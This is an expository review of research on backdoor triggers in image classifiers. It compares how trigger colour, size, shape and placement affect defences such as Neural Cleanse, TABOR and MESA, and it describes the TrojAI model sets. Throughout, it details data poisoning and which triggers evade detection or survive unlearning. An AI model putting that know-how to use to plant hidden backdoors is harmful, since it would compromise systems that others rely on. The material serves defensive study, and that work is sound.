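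How well a trigger colour works can also depend on the target label. *Color Matters* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) studied federated learning, in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. The model learned to recognise hair colour from photographs of faces, and two of the ten participants were malicious. When the target was blond hair, a white face mask worked on 91.7% of pictures and a black one on 84.7%. When the target was black hair, the black mask worked on 99.9% and the white one on 91.3%. Sunglasses showed the same pattern with somewhat smaller gaps. In each comparison, the colour closer to the target class did better, though results for the black mask with the blond target varied widely between runs.

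These two studies used single colours, so they provide little evidence about noise. *BadDet+* (2026) comes closer, comparing a multi-coloured square with plain blue, green, red and yellow ones. Its models are object detectors, which locate and name traffic signs in a scene. In two kinds of attack on two detector designs, the multi-coloured square succeeded between 93.36% and 97.15% of the time. The plain squares ranged from 83.68% to 99.35%, and blue had the lowest rate in all four comparisons. Mixing colours made no clear difference to the attack. It may have made one detector less accurate on ordinary pictures, since in one attack that detector's accuracy score was 53.46 with the blue square and 49.34 with the multi-coloured one. *BadDet+* suggests that the finer pattern was harder for that detector to resolve.

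In a direct comparison, a plain-coloured patch was a more effective trigger than a patch of noise. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, trained networks to drive a car in a simple racing game by copying recorded play. They added a 3-by-3 patch to 5% of the frames in which the recorded driver pressed the accelerator, about 2.3% of all frames. The trained network accelerated on 96.45% of triggered frames with a red patch and on 80.35% with a patch of noise. With no patch, the figure was 30.80%. These figures are averages over ten training runs.

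Kalra and colleagues generated the noise once and used the same patch on every frame, as in the noisy-square test. They attribute its weaker effect to lower visibility, which seems plausible. They drew the values from a normal distribution with a mean of 127 and a standard deviation of 30, on a scale from 0 to 255, so about two thirds fell between 97 and 157. This produces a fairly dull grey speckle with much less contrast than a red patch or a square whose colours span the full range. The weaker effect may also disappear with more poisoning. In the larger test of random squares, where at least 5% of the training data carried the trigger, attack success averaged 99.76% on MNIST and 99.65% on CIFAR-10.

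## Logos, sunglasses and larger patches

Size is the easiest of the remaining properties to test on its own, because an attacker can enlarge a white square without changing its colour or shape. Wang and colleagues enlarged the square on traffic signs from 4 by 4 pixels (1.6% of the picture) to 16 by 16 (25%). The recovered mask grew with the trigger. The anomaly index still flagged the model for squares up to 14 by 14 pixels (19% of the picture). With larger squares, the infected label's mask was about as big as the masks for the other labels, and the index dropped below the threshold.

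The index compares recovered masks, which can be much smaller than the actual triggers. A 14-by-14 square has 196 pixels, while the median mask in the team's public traffic-sign model has a size of about 64. If the models with larger squares were similar, the search must have found patterns that used only a small part of the attacker's square.

Wang and colleagues could detect squares covering up to 39% of the picture on YouTube Face, but only up to 18% on MNIST. They explain that this limit depends mainly on the size of the masks for uninfected labels. To turn every picture into one uninfected digit, a pattern has to make that digit score higher than nine other labels. In the face model, the chosen label has to score higher than 1,282 others, so the pattern generally has to change more of the picture. The masks for uninfected labels are therefore larger, and even a large mask for the infected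 label can be small by comparison.

The number of labels is only a rough guide to the limit, though. The traffic-sign model has more than four times as many labels as the digit model, but its limit was almost the same. The face model also uses different images and a different network from the other two, so the extra labels may not explain the whole gap.

Wang and colleagues add that people can spot a large trigger more easily. This offers some protection when someone looks at the images, but many classifiers run without human inspection.

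### A logo compared with a square

Guo and colleagues varied the trigger's shape as well as its size in *TABOR*, which proposes a modified version of the search. They poisoned traffic-sign models and models for 50 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Half of the triggers were plain squares, white on the traffic signs and black on ImageNet, and the other half were the multi-coloured logo of the Firefox browser. Each shape came in five sizes and two corners, which gave 20 backdoored models per dataset. Sizes ran from 6 by 6 to 14 by 14 pixels on the traffic signs and from 20 by 20 to 100 by 100 on ImageNet, so the largest triggers covered about a fifth of the picture in both. At 6 by 6 pixels, the logo looks more like a patch of mixed colours than a recognisable picture.

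The original search returns misleading patterns for clean models and uninfected labels. In *TABOR*, Guo and colleagues noticed that many of these patterns were very large or scattered, and some covered the traffic sign itself. Even when the search found the attacker's trigger, the recovered pattern sometimes extended beyond the trigger's edges. *TABOR* adds penalties for each of these faults.

The size penalty applies to the mask and to any colours outside it. It leaves the colours under a full-strength mask free, so a multi-coloured logo still costs no more than a white patch of the same shape. The scatter penalty compares each mask value with its neighbours to the right and below, and adds up the squared differences:

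s(M) = Σ (M(i,j) − M(i,j+1))² + Σ (M(i,j) − M(i+1,j))²

For a mask made only of 0s and 1s, this sum is the length of the mask's outline. A solid 4-by-4 mask away from the edge of the picture has four sides of four pixels, so its penalty is 16. A 4-by-4 checkerboard has only eight filled pixels, half as many, but all four neighbours of each one are empty, so its penalty is 32, twice as large. In a corner of the picture, where two sides of the mask have no neighbouring pixels to compare with, the penalty is 8 for the solid square and 28 for the checkerboard.

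This is a real change from the original search, which did not penalize scattered shapes, but its effect may be weak in practice. In the settings that Guo and colleagues list for traffic signs, the scatter penalty has a tenth of the weight of the penalty on mask size. Away from the edge, the checkerboard's longer outline would then add 1.6 units to its penalty relative to the solid square, while its smaller area would subtract at least 8. The checkerboard would therefore still have the lower total on these two penalties alone.

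Another penalty applies to masks that block the main object. The program blanks out the masked area and checks whether the model still labels the picture correctly. If it doesn't, the mask is probably hiding something important. The last penalty is based on whether the recovered trigger produces the target label without the rest of the picture, which should help keep unnecessary pixels out of the trigger.

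### What the overlap scores show

Guo and colleagues measure how well a recovered mask matches the attacker's with a score called F1. It combines precision, the share of the recovered mask that lies on the real trigger, with recall, the share of the real trigger that the recovered mask covers:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 1 means the masks match perfectly, and a mask that misses the trigger entirely scores 0. F1 compares only the masks, so like the overlap score in TrojanZoo, it does not measure whether the colours are right.

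The table gives the average score over the ten models for each shape, calculated from the individual models' scores, with a complete miss counted as 0. One published score for the original search on ImageNet, 0.616, is inconsistent with its precision and recall, which give 0.06, so the average uses 0.06. The last column counts a backdoor as found if the original method flagged the right label.

| Triggers | Mean F1, original search | Mean F1, TABOR | Backdoors found by original method |
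|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, white squares | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1 of 10 |
| Traffic signs, Firefox logos | 0.37 | 0.50 | 4 of 10 |
| ImageNet, black squares | 0.07 | 0.64 | 1 of 10 |
| ImageNet, Firefox logos | 0.09 | 0.21 | 1 of 10 |

Under TABOR, logos were clearly harder to recover than squares on both datasets. The squares were in the top left and bottom right corners and the logos in the other two, so shape and position varied together. Position probably matters little here, because TABOR's average for each shape differed by less than 0.1 between its two corners, while the gap between squares and logos was 0.27 on traffic signs and 0.43 on ImageNet.

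The logo scored low mostly because of poor recall. On traffic signs, TABOR's precision averaged 0.89 for logos and 0.95 for squares, but its recall averaged 0.35 for logos and 0.69 for squares. The recovered masks mostly lay on the logo but covered only about a third of it. As with the white squares of Wang and colleagues, the size penalty may have removed parts that weren't needed to trigger the backdoor.

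We can't tell from this experiment whether the logo's colours or its outline made the difference, since both changed together. Guo and colleagues remark that both methods are relatively robust to colour, but their evidence is the white and black squares, which were on different datasets with different networks. The original method also found only one in ten of either colour. We can therefore infer little from these results about a trigger with many colours.

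*TABOR* also omits the triggers that should test its scatter penalty most severely. Guo and colleagues studied only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners, excluding irregular shapes such as watermarks because they reason that attackers usually choose simple triggers to ensure a high success rate. Their results therefore don't support any claim about jagged or scattered triggers.

### Two conflicting verdicts

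Guo and colleagues conclude that the original search almost completely fails when a trigger's size, shape and position vary, and the detection results in the table are very poor. On traffic signs, they report that the search found five of the 20 backdoors, flagged only a wrong label in one other model and missed the remaining 14. It also flagged the clean model.

Trigger complexity probably doesn't explain these failures, because the original method found more of the logos than of the white squares. With ten models of each, the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the logos were harder to find.

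Guo and colleagues' result for white squares also directly conflicts with the size test by Wang and colleagues. Both teams used German traffic signs, networks with six convolutional layers and white squares between 6 and 14 pixels wide. Wang and colleagues report that the index, averaged over ten rounds, was above the threshold throughout this range. Guo and colleagues used one model for each combination of size and corner, and report that the same method missed nine squares out of ten.

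Guo and colleagues suggest that a trigger's size, shape and position affect how many misleading patterns surround it, and that the real trigger is harder to find when there are more of them. This could be true, but it doesn't explain why two teams got opposite results with such similar triggers.

The overlap scores suggest a more ordinary explanation, that the original search stopped far short of the smallest working pattern. For the 6-by-6 white square in the bottom right corner, the search had a recall of 0.750 and a precision of 0.186. Its mask covered 27 of the trigger's 36 pixels and had a total size of 27/0.186, or about 145, while the attacker's own square would have worked with a mask of 36. Wang and colleagues' own masks for white squares were all smaller than the attacker's.

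A mask four times too large will fail a test based on size. The two teams may have run the search differently. Guo and colleagues mention that both methods used *TABOR*'s procedure for adjusting the penalties, which may not have shrunk the masks as effectively as the original program. Whatever the cause, the trigger in this example was as plain as any that Wang and colleagues used.

### Separating the search from the index

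In a follow-up, *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Guo, Wang and colleagues tested 20 backdoored models on each of five datasets, again with triggers of different shapes, sizes and positions. They compared the original method, the original search with a new index, and their complete method, which helps to show which part of the original method failed.

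The new index considers more than mask size. It trims each recovered mask to the pixels that matter most to the model's output, then measures how much of the mask was lost and how reliably the pattern worked. A planted trigger should lose little of its mask and work almost every time, and a misleading pattern should do worse on both measures.

A backdoor counts as found in the table if the method flagged the right label, even if it also flagged others. The last two columns give the average success of the attacker's trigger after unlearning with whatever triggers each method had detected.

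| Dataset | Found by original method | Found with original search and new index | Found by TABOR | Attack success after repair, original method | Attack success after repair, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 30.3% | 11.2% |
| GTSRB | 5 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 75.5% | 1.5% |
| ImageNet | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 89.6% | 5.8% |
| LFW (faces) | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 47.5% | 8.6% |
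| YouTube Face | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 36.0% | 4.8% |

Over all five datasets, the original method found 54 of the 100 backdoors. Replacing only the index raised this to 82, so in at least 28 models the original search had already returned something that could be identified as a trigger with a better index. The main weakness was judging a pattern by its size. This is consistent with the size test, and Guo and colleagues report that the original method's failures on MNIST included several models with large triggers.

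The original method's poor repair figures combine failures to detect the backdoor with failures to remove it, because a defender repairs only what the index flags. On traffic signs, the original method failed to flag the right label in 15 of the 20 models. If attack success in those models stayed at 99.9%, it must have averaged about 2% in the other five after repair to give the overall average of 75.5%. TABOR's average was 1.5%. Once the index had flagged them, the original search's triggers were apparently good enough for unlearning on this dataset, even though they matched the real triggers poorly.

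Guo and colleagues argue that a more accurate trigger improves the repair, and the YouTube Face results give some support for this. By the same calculation, attack success after repair averages about 15% for the models that the original method flagged correctly, compared with 4.8% for TABOR.

The 2020 paper no longer uses the penalties on scattered masks and on masks that block the main object, which could suggest that a preference for compact shapes had contributed little. Its average overlap scores for traffic signs and ImageNet match those from the 2019 experiments to within rounding, although the method had changed, so they may be the same results. If they are, we can't use them to judge the effect of dropping the penalties.

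TABOR takes two to three times as long as the original search. It also flagged uninfected labels in five of the traffic-sign models and four of the ImageNet models. Guo and colleagues consider these false alarms a minor problem because repairing an uninfected label does little harm.

They also acknowledge that an attacker could break their assumptions with a very large trigger or one that covers the main object. For such cases, they recommend the original search with the new index. They again limit their claims to regular shapes, but they did test the released watermark model from the Trojan Attack. Both methods flagged the right label.

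### Sunglasses and other accessories

Sunglasses are larger than the usual corner patch, have a more complicated outline, and cover the eyes, which a face-recognition network presumably relies on. In *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses*, Veldanda and Garg (2020) used sunglasses as the trigger for a backdoor in a YouTube Face model, and the attack worked on 99.98% of pictures. The original search recovered patterns of the wrong size, shape and colour.

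Unlearning with a recovered pattern reduced attack success to 38.09%, even though Veldanda and Garg supplied the label to examine, which a real defender would not have had. With the label again supplied, attack success for a lipstick trigger on the same dataset fell from 91.51% to 28.44%. For a Post-it note on a traffic sign, it fell from 99.82% to 12.39% without any help.

The recovered pattern probably contributed to the partial repair. Veldanda and Garg also tried fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean pictures rarely activate and then retrains the network on clean data. Afterward, the sunglasses still triggered the backdoor on 95.97% of pictures.

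Veldanda and Garg blame the search's assumption that a trigger is small and in one piece. The point about size is fair, because the index relies on triggers being small, but the original search doesn't favor connected shapes. Size alone also seems unlikely to explain the sunglasses result, because Wang and colleagues detected white squares covering up to 39% of the picture on the same dataset. The sunglasses' position over the eyes may have mattered as much as their outline.

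Other models in the same study suggest that how well unlearning removes a trigger depends on the other backdoors in the network as well as the trigger's appearance. Veldanda and Garg trained one network with three triggers (lipstick, coloured eyebrows and sunglasses) for the same target label, and unlearning reduced the sunglasses' success rate from 100% to 8.67%. In another network trained on the same dataset, each trigger had its own target label, and the sunglasses still worked on 95.68% of pictures after unlearning. Veldanda and Garg supplied the target labels in both cases.

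In the study, a fixed noise trigger on MNIST was easier to defend against than the sunglasses were. Unlearning reduced its success rate from 100% to 4.77% when the defender was given the target label. The comparison with the face models isn't fair, because this was a single model on an easy dataset and the attacker had planted the backdoor without changing any training labels. Still, the result agrees with those for the noisy squares.

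The worst result came from a CIFAR-10 model whose backdoor activated only when a picture contained both a yellow triangle and a red square. Unlearning barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 99.9% to 99.82%. Both shapes are simple, so the failure probably had more to do with the trigger requiring both at once than with their outlines or colours.

TABOR penalises masks that block the main object, which helps the search find corner patches but might make it worse at finding sunglasses. If the model can't recognise a face with the eyes blanked out, the penalty counts against the correct mask.

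### The network can matter more than the trigger

In tests by Qiu and colleagues on deeper networks, the index usually failed even with plain white triggers. This suggests that defenders should expect trouble from simple triggers as well as elaborate ones like the sunglasses.

The only success was on CIFAR-10 with VGG19, the shallowest of the four networks. The other three had 101, 150 and 152 layers. As networks got deeper, the gap in the index between clean and backdoored models tended to shrink. The backdoors had success rates between 99.35% and 99.88% in all four networks, so weak backdoors can't explain the misses.

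The number of adjustable weights doesn't explain them either. The 152-layer network had 33.2 million, fewer than VGG19's 39.0 million. Qiu and colleagues suggest that deeper networks turn a picture into more abstract features, which makes it harder for the search to reconstruct the trigger's pixels. The explanation fits the patterns they recovered, but they didn't test it separately. They also trained only one clean and one backdoored model for each combination of network and dataset.

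Guo and colleagues tested the original method on two deeper networks, one for traffic signs with an 8-by-8 white square as the trigger, and one for ImageNet with a 40-by-40 Firefox logo. The method found both backdoors, although it had missed the same triggers in the shallower networks. Two models are too few to show that depth helps detection, but the results don't support their earlier conclusion that a more complicated network makes no difference.

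In a November 2025 review, Abad and colleagues examined 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, on four network designs and datasets ranging from MNIST to the full 1,000-class ImageNet. The defences varied substantially in effectiveness between set-ups, and several did much worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks than their original papers had reported.

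The review also helps explain why there is little evidence on complicated patches. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on the full ImageNet. Most papers used simple, visible patches as triggers. Abad and colleagues also criticise papers for rarely reporting how a defence behaves when there is no backdoor. Guo and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both found that the original index sometimes flagged clean models. If a test includes too few clean models, a method that raises many false alarms can seem good at finding complicated triggers.

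## Fifty-one black-and-white patterns

Wang and colleagues and Guo and colleagues each tested only a few kinds of trigger, so their results give little evidence of how much the outcome varies between patterns. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) tested every 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern, apart from rotated, mirrored and inverted copies. Unlearning with a single recovered trigger worked well on some patterns but was unreliable on others. In the worst case, the attacker's trigger still worked on more than half of the pictures.

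### From 512 patterns to 51

Each of the nine pixels can be black or white, which gives 2⁹ = 512 patterns. Training a model for each would have taken too much computing, so Qiao and colleagues counted two patterns as the same if a rotation, a reflection or a swap of black and white turns one into the other. Rotations and reflections alone reduce the 512 patterns to 102. Swapping the colours then pairs each of the 102 with a different one, because nine pixels can't be split equally between black and white. That leaves 51 patterns, including the plain square, stripes, the checkerboard and many irregular arrangements.

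A network may respond differently to patterns in the same group. For example, the reduction counts a white square and a black one as one pattern, although Abad and colleagues sometimes found a large difference between the two. NeurIPS (2019), which accepted the paper, also listed "class equivalency" and the choice of triggers among the points to improve.

For each pattern, Qiao and colleagues started from the same 18-layer network, which classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They put the trigger at a random position on 1% of the 50,000 training images and trained the network for ten more passes, using the same target label for every pattern. The trigger covered 9 of 1,024 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture. All 51 patterns were easy to plant, with success rates from 92.3% to 99.8% and no loss of accuracy on clean pictures.

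### A whole set of triggers works

Qiao and colleagues began the study because repeated searches of the same backdoored model, each from a different random starting point, produced very different triggers. A 3-by-3 colour pattern has 27 colour values, so each pattern is a point in a 27-dimensional space. In a CIFAR-10 model with one planted trigger, the recovered triggers formed a continuous region of that space. The attacker's trigger was one point in that region, and many other points had higher success rates.

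The network had therefore generalised during training from one pattern to a set of patterns. Each search ends at whichever pattern is easiest to reach from its starting point, so repeated searches produce different results. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues recovering off-white pixels from white squares.

Any pattern in the set is enough to detect the backdoor, but unlearning it is harder because retraining on one pattern may weaken the model's response only to that pattern and similar ones. If the patterns in the set vary widely, the attacker's trigger can be too different from the recovered one for retraining to affect it.

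In the clearest example, Qiao and colleagues found that a model with a checkerboard backdoor responded to the checkerboard, its inverse, and some patterns in between. The checkerboard and its inverse differ at all nine pixels, the most that two 3-by-3 patterns can differ. A defender whose search returns the inverse would retrain on the exact opposite of the attacker's trigger. The two patterns also have no obvious compromise, since their average is a plain grey square.

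The random positions may explain why the inverse works. Moving a checkerboard one pixel to the side swaps its black and white pixels, so a network that has learned to spot fine alternation anywhere in the picture may respond to it whichever colour comes first. Qiao and colleagues do not test this explanation.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, also found many working triggers at a larger scale. They backdoored ImageNet classifiers with a 30-by-30 square of random colours, using three poisoning methods and either two or five classes. They then made substitute triggers of the same size by hand-picking patches from pictures that an optimiser had altered to change the classifier's output. The substitutes looked very different from the original but had higher success rates in all six classifiers (67.9% to 99.8%, against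 59.0% to 94.0%). Some of the gaps are small, and the tests used only 50 or 200 pictures. Patches made in the same way caused few errors in clean classifiers, so the substitutes probably worked because of the backdoor.

Sun and colleagues also compared triggers of several colours, including one of random noise. The coloured regions in the altered pictures mostly matched the trigger's colours, except when the trigger was noise. A person inspecting such pictures may therefore be unable to tell what a noise trigger looks like.

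### How MESA works

Qiao and colleagues designed a defence, the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA), that recovers the whole set of working triggers instead of just one. It trains a generator, a small network that turns random numbers into triggers. Generators normally learn from examples, such as photographs of faces for a generator that draws faces. MESA has no examples to use, because even the attacker does not know which other triggers work. But a defender can test any candidate by pasting it onto clean pictures and running the model.

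MESA uses this test to guide the generator. For a candidate trigger x, let F(x) be the average probability that the model gives to the target label when x is pasted onto clean pictures. This stands in for the attack success rate, which changes in jumps and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. The defender chooses a level β, such as 0.8, and trains the generator to make the following quantity as small as possible:

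max(0, β − F(x)) − α·H

The first term penalises triggers that score below the level β. If β is 0.8, a trigger that scores 0.7 adds a penalty of 0.1, while triggers that score 0.85 and 0.99 add none. Once its triggers score above β, the generator therefore cannot reduce this term further by concentrating on the strongest one.

H estimates the entropy of the generator's output, which measures how varied the triggers are. Subtracting it rewards variety. Entropy is hard to compute directly for patterns with many colour values, so Qiao and colleagues train a second network to estimate how much the triggers reveal about the random numbers fed into the generator. If the generator always produced the same trigger, its output would reveal nothing about those numbers, and H would be zero. H rises as the output varies more with the input.

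The number α sets the weight of this reward. When Qiao and colleagues set it to 0, the generator produced only a few different triggers. When they set it to 10, the triggers varied so much that many no longer worked well. They used 0.1 in the main experiments.

The "staircase" comes from repeating the process at several levels. Every trigger that scores above 0.9 also scores above 0.8 and 0.5, so each set contains the sets for higher levels. If the levels are evenly spaced, the number of levels a trigger exceeds gives its approximate score. With ten levels, a trigger that exceeds six of them has a score between 0.6 and 0.7. Together, the sets approximate the score of every possible trigger in steps, which become finer with more levels. In practice, Qiao and colleagues trained three generators, at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and used them separately or mixed together.

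The last stage is unlearning. At each training step, the defender draws new triggers from the generator, instead of reusing a single one, and pastes them onto about 1% of the images. Qiao and colleagues used 8,000 clean images for both the search and ten passes of retraining, and held out another 2,000 to measure the result.

### What retraining left behind

MESA can also identify the target label. Qiao and colleagues ran it on each of the ten CIFAR-10 labels with β set to 0.8. For the true target, the generated triggers had an average success rate above 94.3% in all 51 models, while for every other label the average stayed below 5.8%. MESA compares success rates at a fixed trigger size, whereas Neural Cleanse compares mask sizes.

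The patterns differed much more in how well a single recovered trigger removed the backdoor. To test this, Qiao and colleagues ran a simple search ten times on each model and retrained the model separately with each recovered trigger. This worked about as well as MESA on the easy patterns, but results on the hard ones varied greatly between runs, and in the worst case the attacker's trigger still succeeded over 51% of the time. With MESA at a level of 0.9, the worst-case success rate was 5.9%.

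MESA reduced the attack's average success rate to 3.4% across the 51 patterns. Retraining with the attacker's own trigger, which a real defender would not have, reduced it to 2.4%, so MESA came close to the best this kind of retraining could do. The choice of level made little difference, since the rate stayed below 9.1% for every pattern at all three levels and for the mixture.

Qiao and colleagues trained only one model for each pattern, so we cannot separate the difficulty caused by the pattern from chance differences between training runs. The ten searches show how much the recovered triggers vary within one model. Testing whether, say, a particular L-shape is always hard to unlearn would require training several models with that same pattern.

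They also used the ten recovered triggers one at a time. A defender could instead retrain on all ten together, which would supply some variety without a generator. Without a test of this, we can't tell how much of MESA's advantage comes from modelling the set and how much from using more than one trigger.

After retraining, they tested only the attacker's own trigger. Other triggers in the set might still work, and *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found alternative triggers that still worked after defences had disabled the original.

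### Random colours were no harder

In an appendix, Qiao and colleagues also tested coloured noise. They generated ten 3-by-3 triggers with independent random values of red, green and blue, and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels. Retraining with MESA left these triggers with an average success rate of about 2%, compared with about 4% for the black-and-white patterns.

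The random triggers did slightly worse for the attacker despite their variety of colours, which suggests that such variety does not make a backdoor harder to remove. This agrees with the results of Wang and colleagues for noisy squares. The difficult cases in this study were among the black-and-white patterns, some of which, like the checkerboard, are very regular.

Qiao and colleagues chose black and white partly to include such special cases. A plain black square requires all 27 colour values to be zero, which has a chance of about 1 in 10⁶⁵ if each value is drawn at random from 256 possibilities. A test using only random colours would practically never include the plain square, the stripes or the checkerboard.

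Black-and-white patterns may be harder to reverse-engineer because each colour value is either 0 or 1. Each value is therefore 1 away from its inverse, while a random value between 0 and 1 is only 1/2 away on average. If a network responds to both a pattern and its inverse, a search that finds the inverse will usually end up farther from the attacker's trigger when the pattern is black and white.

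The control's sample of ten random triggers could easily have included no rare hard cases. The averages of 2% and 4% are both for MESA, which also handled the hard black-and-white patterns well, so they do not show whether a single recovered trigger would be equally reliable against random colours.

### A known size and a simplified opponent

Qiao and colleagues assume that the defender knows the trigger's approximate size, and in their experiments the generator always produced patches of exactly the right size and shape. Neural Cleanse has to find the size and shape through its mask. Qiao and colleagues suggest that a future version of their method could learn a transparency value for each pixel, which would serve the same purpose as a mask.

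Their comparison method was also a stand-in for Neural Cleanse. It started from a random 3-by-3 patch and adjusted the colours for five passes over the data, with no mask and no size penalty. Being given the trigger's size should have helped it, but the short search may have limited it. The 51% may therefore not apply to the full method of Wang and colleagues.

*DHBE* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2023) provides a better comparison. The researchers ran the recovery and unlearning routines of Neural Cleanse and MESA on 18-layer CIFAR-10 models, supplying the target label and 1,000 clean images. The models came from three attacks with square triggers of three sizes. In the clean-label attack, the attacker poisons only images from the target class, so every label stays correct, and distorts them to make the network rely more on the trigger.

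| Attack | Trigger size | Attack success before | After unlearning, Neural Cleanse | After unlearning, MESA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2 × 2 | 100.00% | 6.96% | 0.98% |
| BadNets | 3 × 3 | 100.00% | 17.83% | 0.06% |
| BadNets | 5 × 5 | 100.00% | 0.66% | 0.11% |
| Clean-label | 2 × 2 | 46.32% | 21.13% | 0.48% |
| Clean-label | 3 × 3 | 93.45% | 54.45% | 0.37% |
| Clean-label | 5 × 5 | 100.00% | 73.79% | 0.13% |
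| Trojan Attack | 2 × 2 | 56.20% | 1.44% | 0.14% |
| Trojan Attack | 3 × 3 | 89.91% | 0.58% | 0.08% |
| Trojan Attack | 5 × 5 | 99.91% | 0.14% | 0.11% |

On average, the attack still succeeded 19.66% of the time after Neural Cleanse and 0.27% after MESA. MESA also reduced accuracy slightly less, by 0.8 percentage points compared with 1.5. These results support the main claim of Qiao and colleagues using a fuller version of the rival method.

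In the table's results, the way the attacker planted the backdoor seems to have mattered more than the complexity of the trigger's colours. Neural Cleanse did worst against the clean-label attack and removed the Trojan Attack's triggers most thoroughly, even though that attack tunes its colours to particular neurons. Yan and colleagues planted the Trojan Attack triggers by retraining only the final layer, which may have made those backdoors easy to undo. Retraining on 2,000 clean pictures alone cut the success rates of the two smaller triggers to below 0.2%.

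Unlearning based on a single recovered trigger could also fail unpredictably. In models that recognised 100 people from the VGGFace2 dataset, unlearning with Neural Cleanse reduced the attack success rate of a 3-by-3 BadNets trigger to 0.01% but left that of a 5-by-5 trigger at 97.05%. MESA reduced both rates to zero.

Yan and colleagues then tested pictures containing several copies of the trigger. For the CIFAR-10 BadNets triggers, the average success rate after unlearning with Neural Cleanse was 8.66% with one copy, 39.44% with four and 72.12% with nine. After unlearning with MESA, the rates were 0.41%, 3.32% and 11.63%. A model can therefore still respond weakly to a trigger even when a single copy rarely succeeds.

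MESA did much worse outside the setting Qiao and colleagues designed it for. In *NNoculation*, Veldanda, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried it on eight models whose triggers were mostly larger or more unusual, including sunglasses, lipstick and combinations of shapes. MESA did not identify the target label in any of them, while Neural Cleanse identified it in two. Veldanda and colleagues judged five of the eight to be outside MESA's scope. When they supplied the target label for the sunglasses model, MESA reduced attack success to 1.88%, compared with 38.09% for Neural Cleanse, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 97.89% to 77.64%.

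Size alone may be a serious obstacle. A 30-by-30 trigger has 2,700 colour values instead of 27, so the generator has a far larger space to cover. When Sun and colleagues used MESA on their ImageNet classifiers, its triggers worked on only 35.9% to 65.3% of pictures, less than the attacker's own trigger in every case. This shows that MESA found weak members of the set or missed much of it. They did not use the triggers for unlearning, so the result does not show how well a repair would have worked.

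### Moving and dimming the trigger

Small changes to a trigger can sharply reduce its success rate, so a backdoor that responds to a wide set of triggers will not necessarily respond to every rough copy. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) planted a 3-by-3 trigger of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, using networks of 19 and 34 layers. Moving the trigger by two or three pixels at test time cut its success rate from 100% to below 50%. Mirroring the whole picture, which puts the trigger in the opposite corner, cut the rate to about 1% in both networks.

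The trigger's grey pixels had a brightness of 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Raising the brightness did not weaken the attack, but lowering it made the attack much weaker, possibly because the grey pixels then contrasted less with the black ones.

These findings are compatible with those of Qiao and colleagues, whose triggers appeared at random positions during training, so their networks had to respond to the pattern anywhere in the picture. Li and colleagues always put the trigger in the same corner, so their network was not trained to respond to it elsewhere. They report that a backdoor tolerates such changes much better if the poisoned training pictures vary in the same ways.

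The brightness test is also consistent with this. A set of working triggers can extend far towards brighter greys but end abruptly in another direction. An optimiser searches for any changes that keep the trigger working, so the triggers it recovers can differ greatly from the original, even when a small change of another kind would disable the original.

A narrower set might make unlearning easier, because one recovered trigger would cover more of it. In tests by Li and colleagues, Neural Cleanse reduced the black-and-grey trigger's success rate to 0.6% in one network and 0.7% in the other, although accuracy in the 19-layer network fell from 91.9% to 83.3%. These success rates are far lower than in the worst cases in the study of 51 patterns, and the trigger's fixed position may have contributed. But Li and colleagues' result covers only one pattern, which could have been one of the easy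 ones.

Where the attacker places the trigger during training also affects how well the network learns the backdoor. Abad and colleagues found that small triggers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 worked about equally well in any corner but worse in the middle. On TinyImageNet, triggers worked reliably only in the middle. The researchers suggest this is because the main object is usually centred in the first two datasets and often off-centre in the third.

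*Gradient Shaping* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) later reported that the more a trigger can be distorted and still work, the easier it generally is for a defender to recover.

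## Random polygons in the TrojAI programme

Guo and colleagues left irregular shapes out of their tests because they expected attackers to choose simple ones. The largest test of irregular outlines came from TrojAI, a research programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Its first four rounds used about 5,800 image classifiers, roughly half of them backdoored, and many of the triggers were polygons with randomly drawn outlines. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) built the models and scored the competing teams.

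Each polygon has an irregular outline and a single flat colour, so the rounds provide good evidence about shape and size but little about noisy colours.

### How NIST built the models

NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* describes round 1, in which each model sorts invented traffic signs into five classes. The signs appear against photographs of roads, in varying weather and at different angles. The trigger is a randomly coloured polygon with 3 to 12 sides, stuck to the sign like a Post-it note. It covers either 6% or 20% of the sign, give or take four percentage points.

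NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* describes a harder second round. Each trigger was either a polygon, now covering 2% to 25% of the image area, or one of five photo filters that change the whole picture. The models had between 5 and 25 classes, and a trigger could work on pictures from one, two or all of them.

Round 3 kept this design and added adversarial training, according to NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*. In adversarial training, a network learns partly from pictures slightly changed to fool it, so that small changes are less likely to fool it later. For Round 4, TrojAI's *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) announced models with several triggers at once and triggers that work only under certain conditions. For example, a polygon might work only in one part of the picture or only if it was red.

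| Round | Models released to teams | Models kept back for scoring | Network designs | Triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 3 | Polygons |
| 2 | 1,104 | 288 | 23 | Polygons or photo filters |
| 3 | 1,008 | 576 | 23 | As in round 2, with adversarial training |
| 4 | 1,007 | 576 | As before, without the largest | Several in some models, some with conditions |

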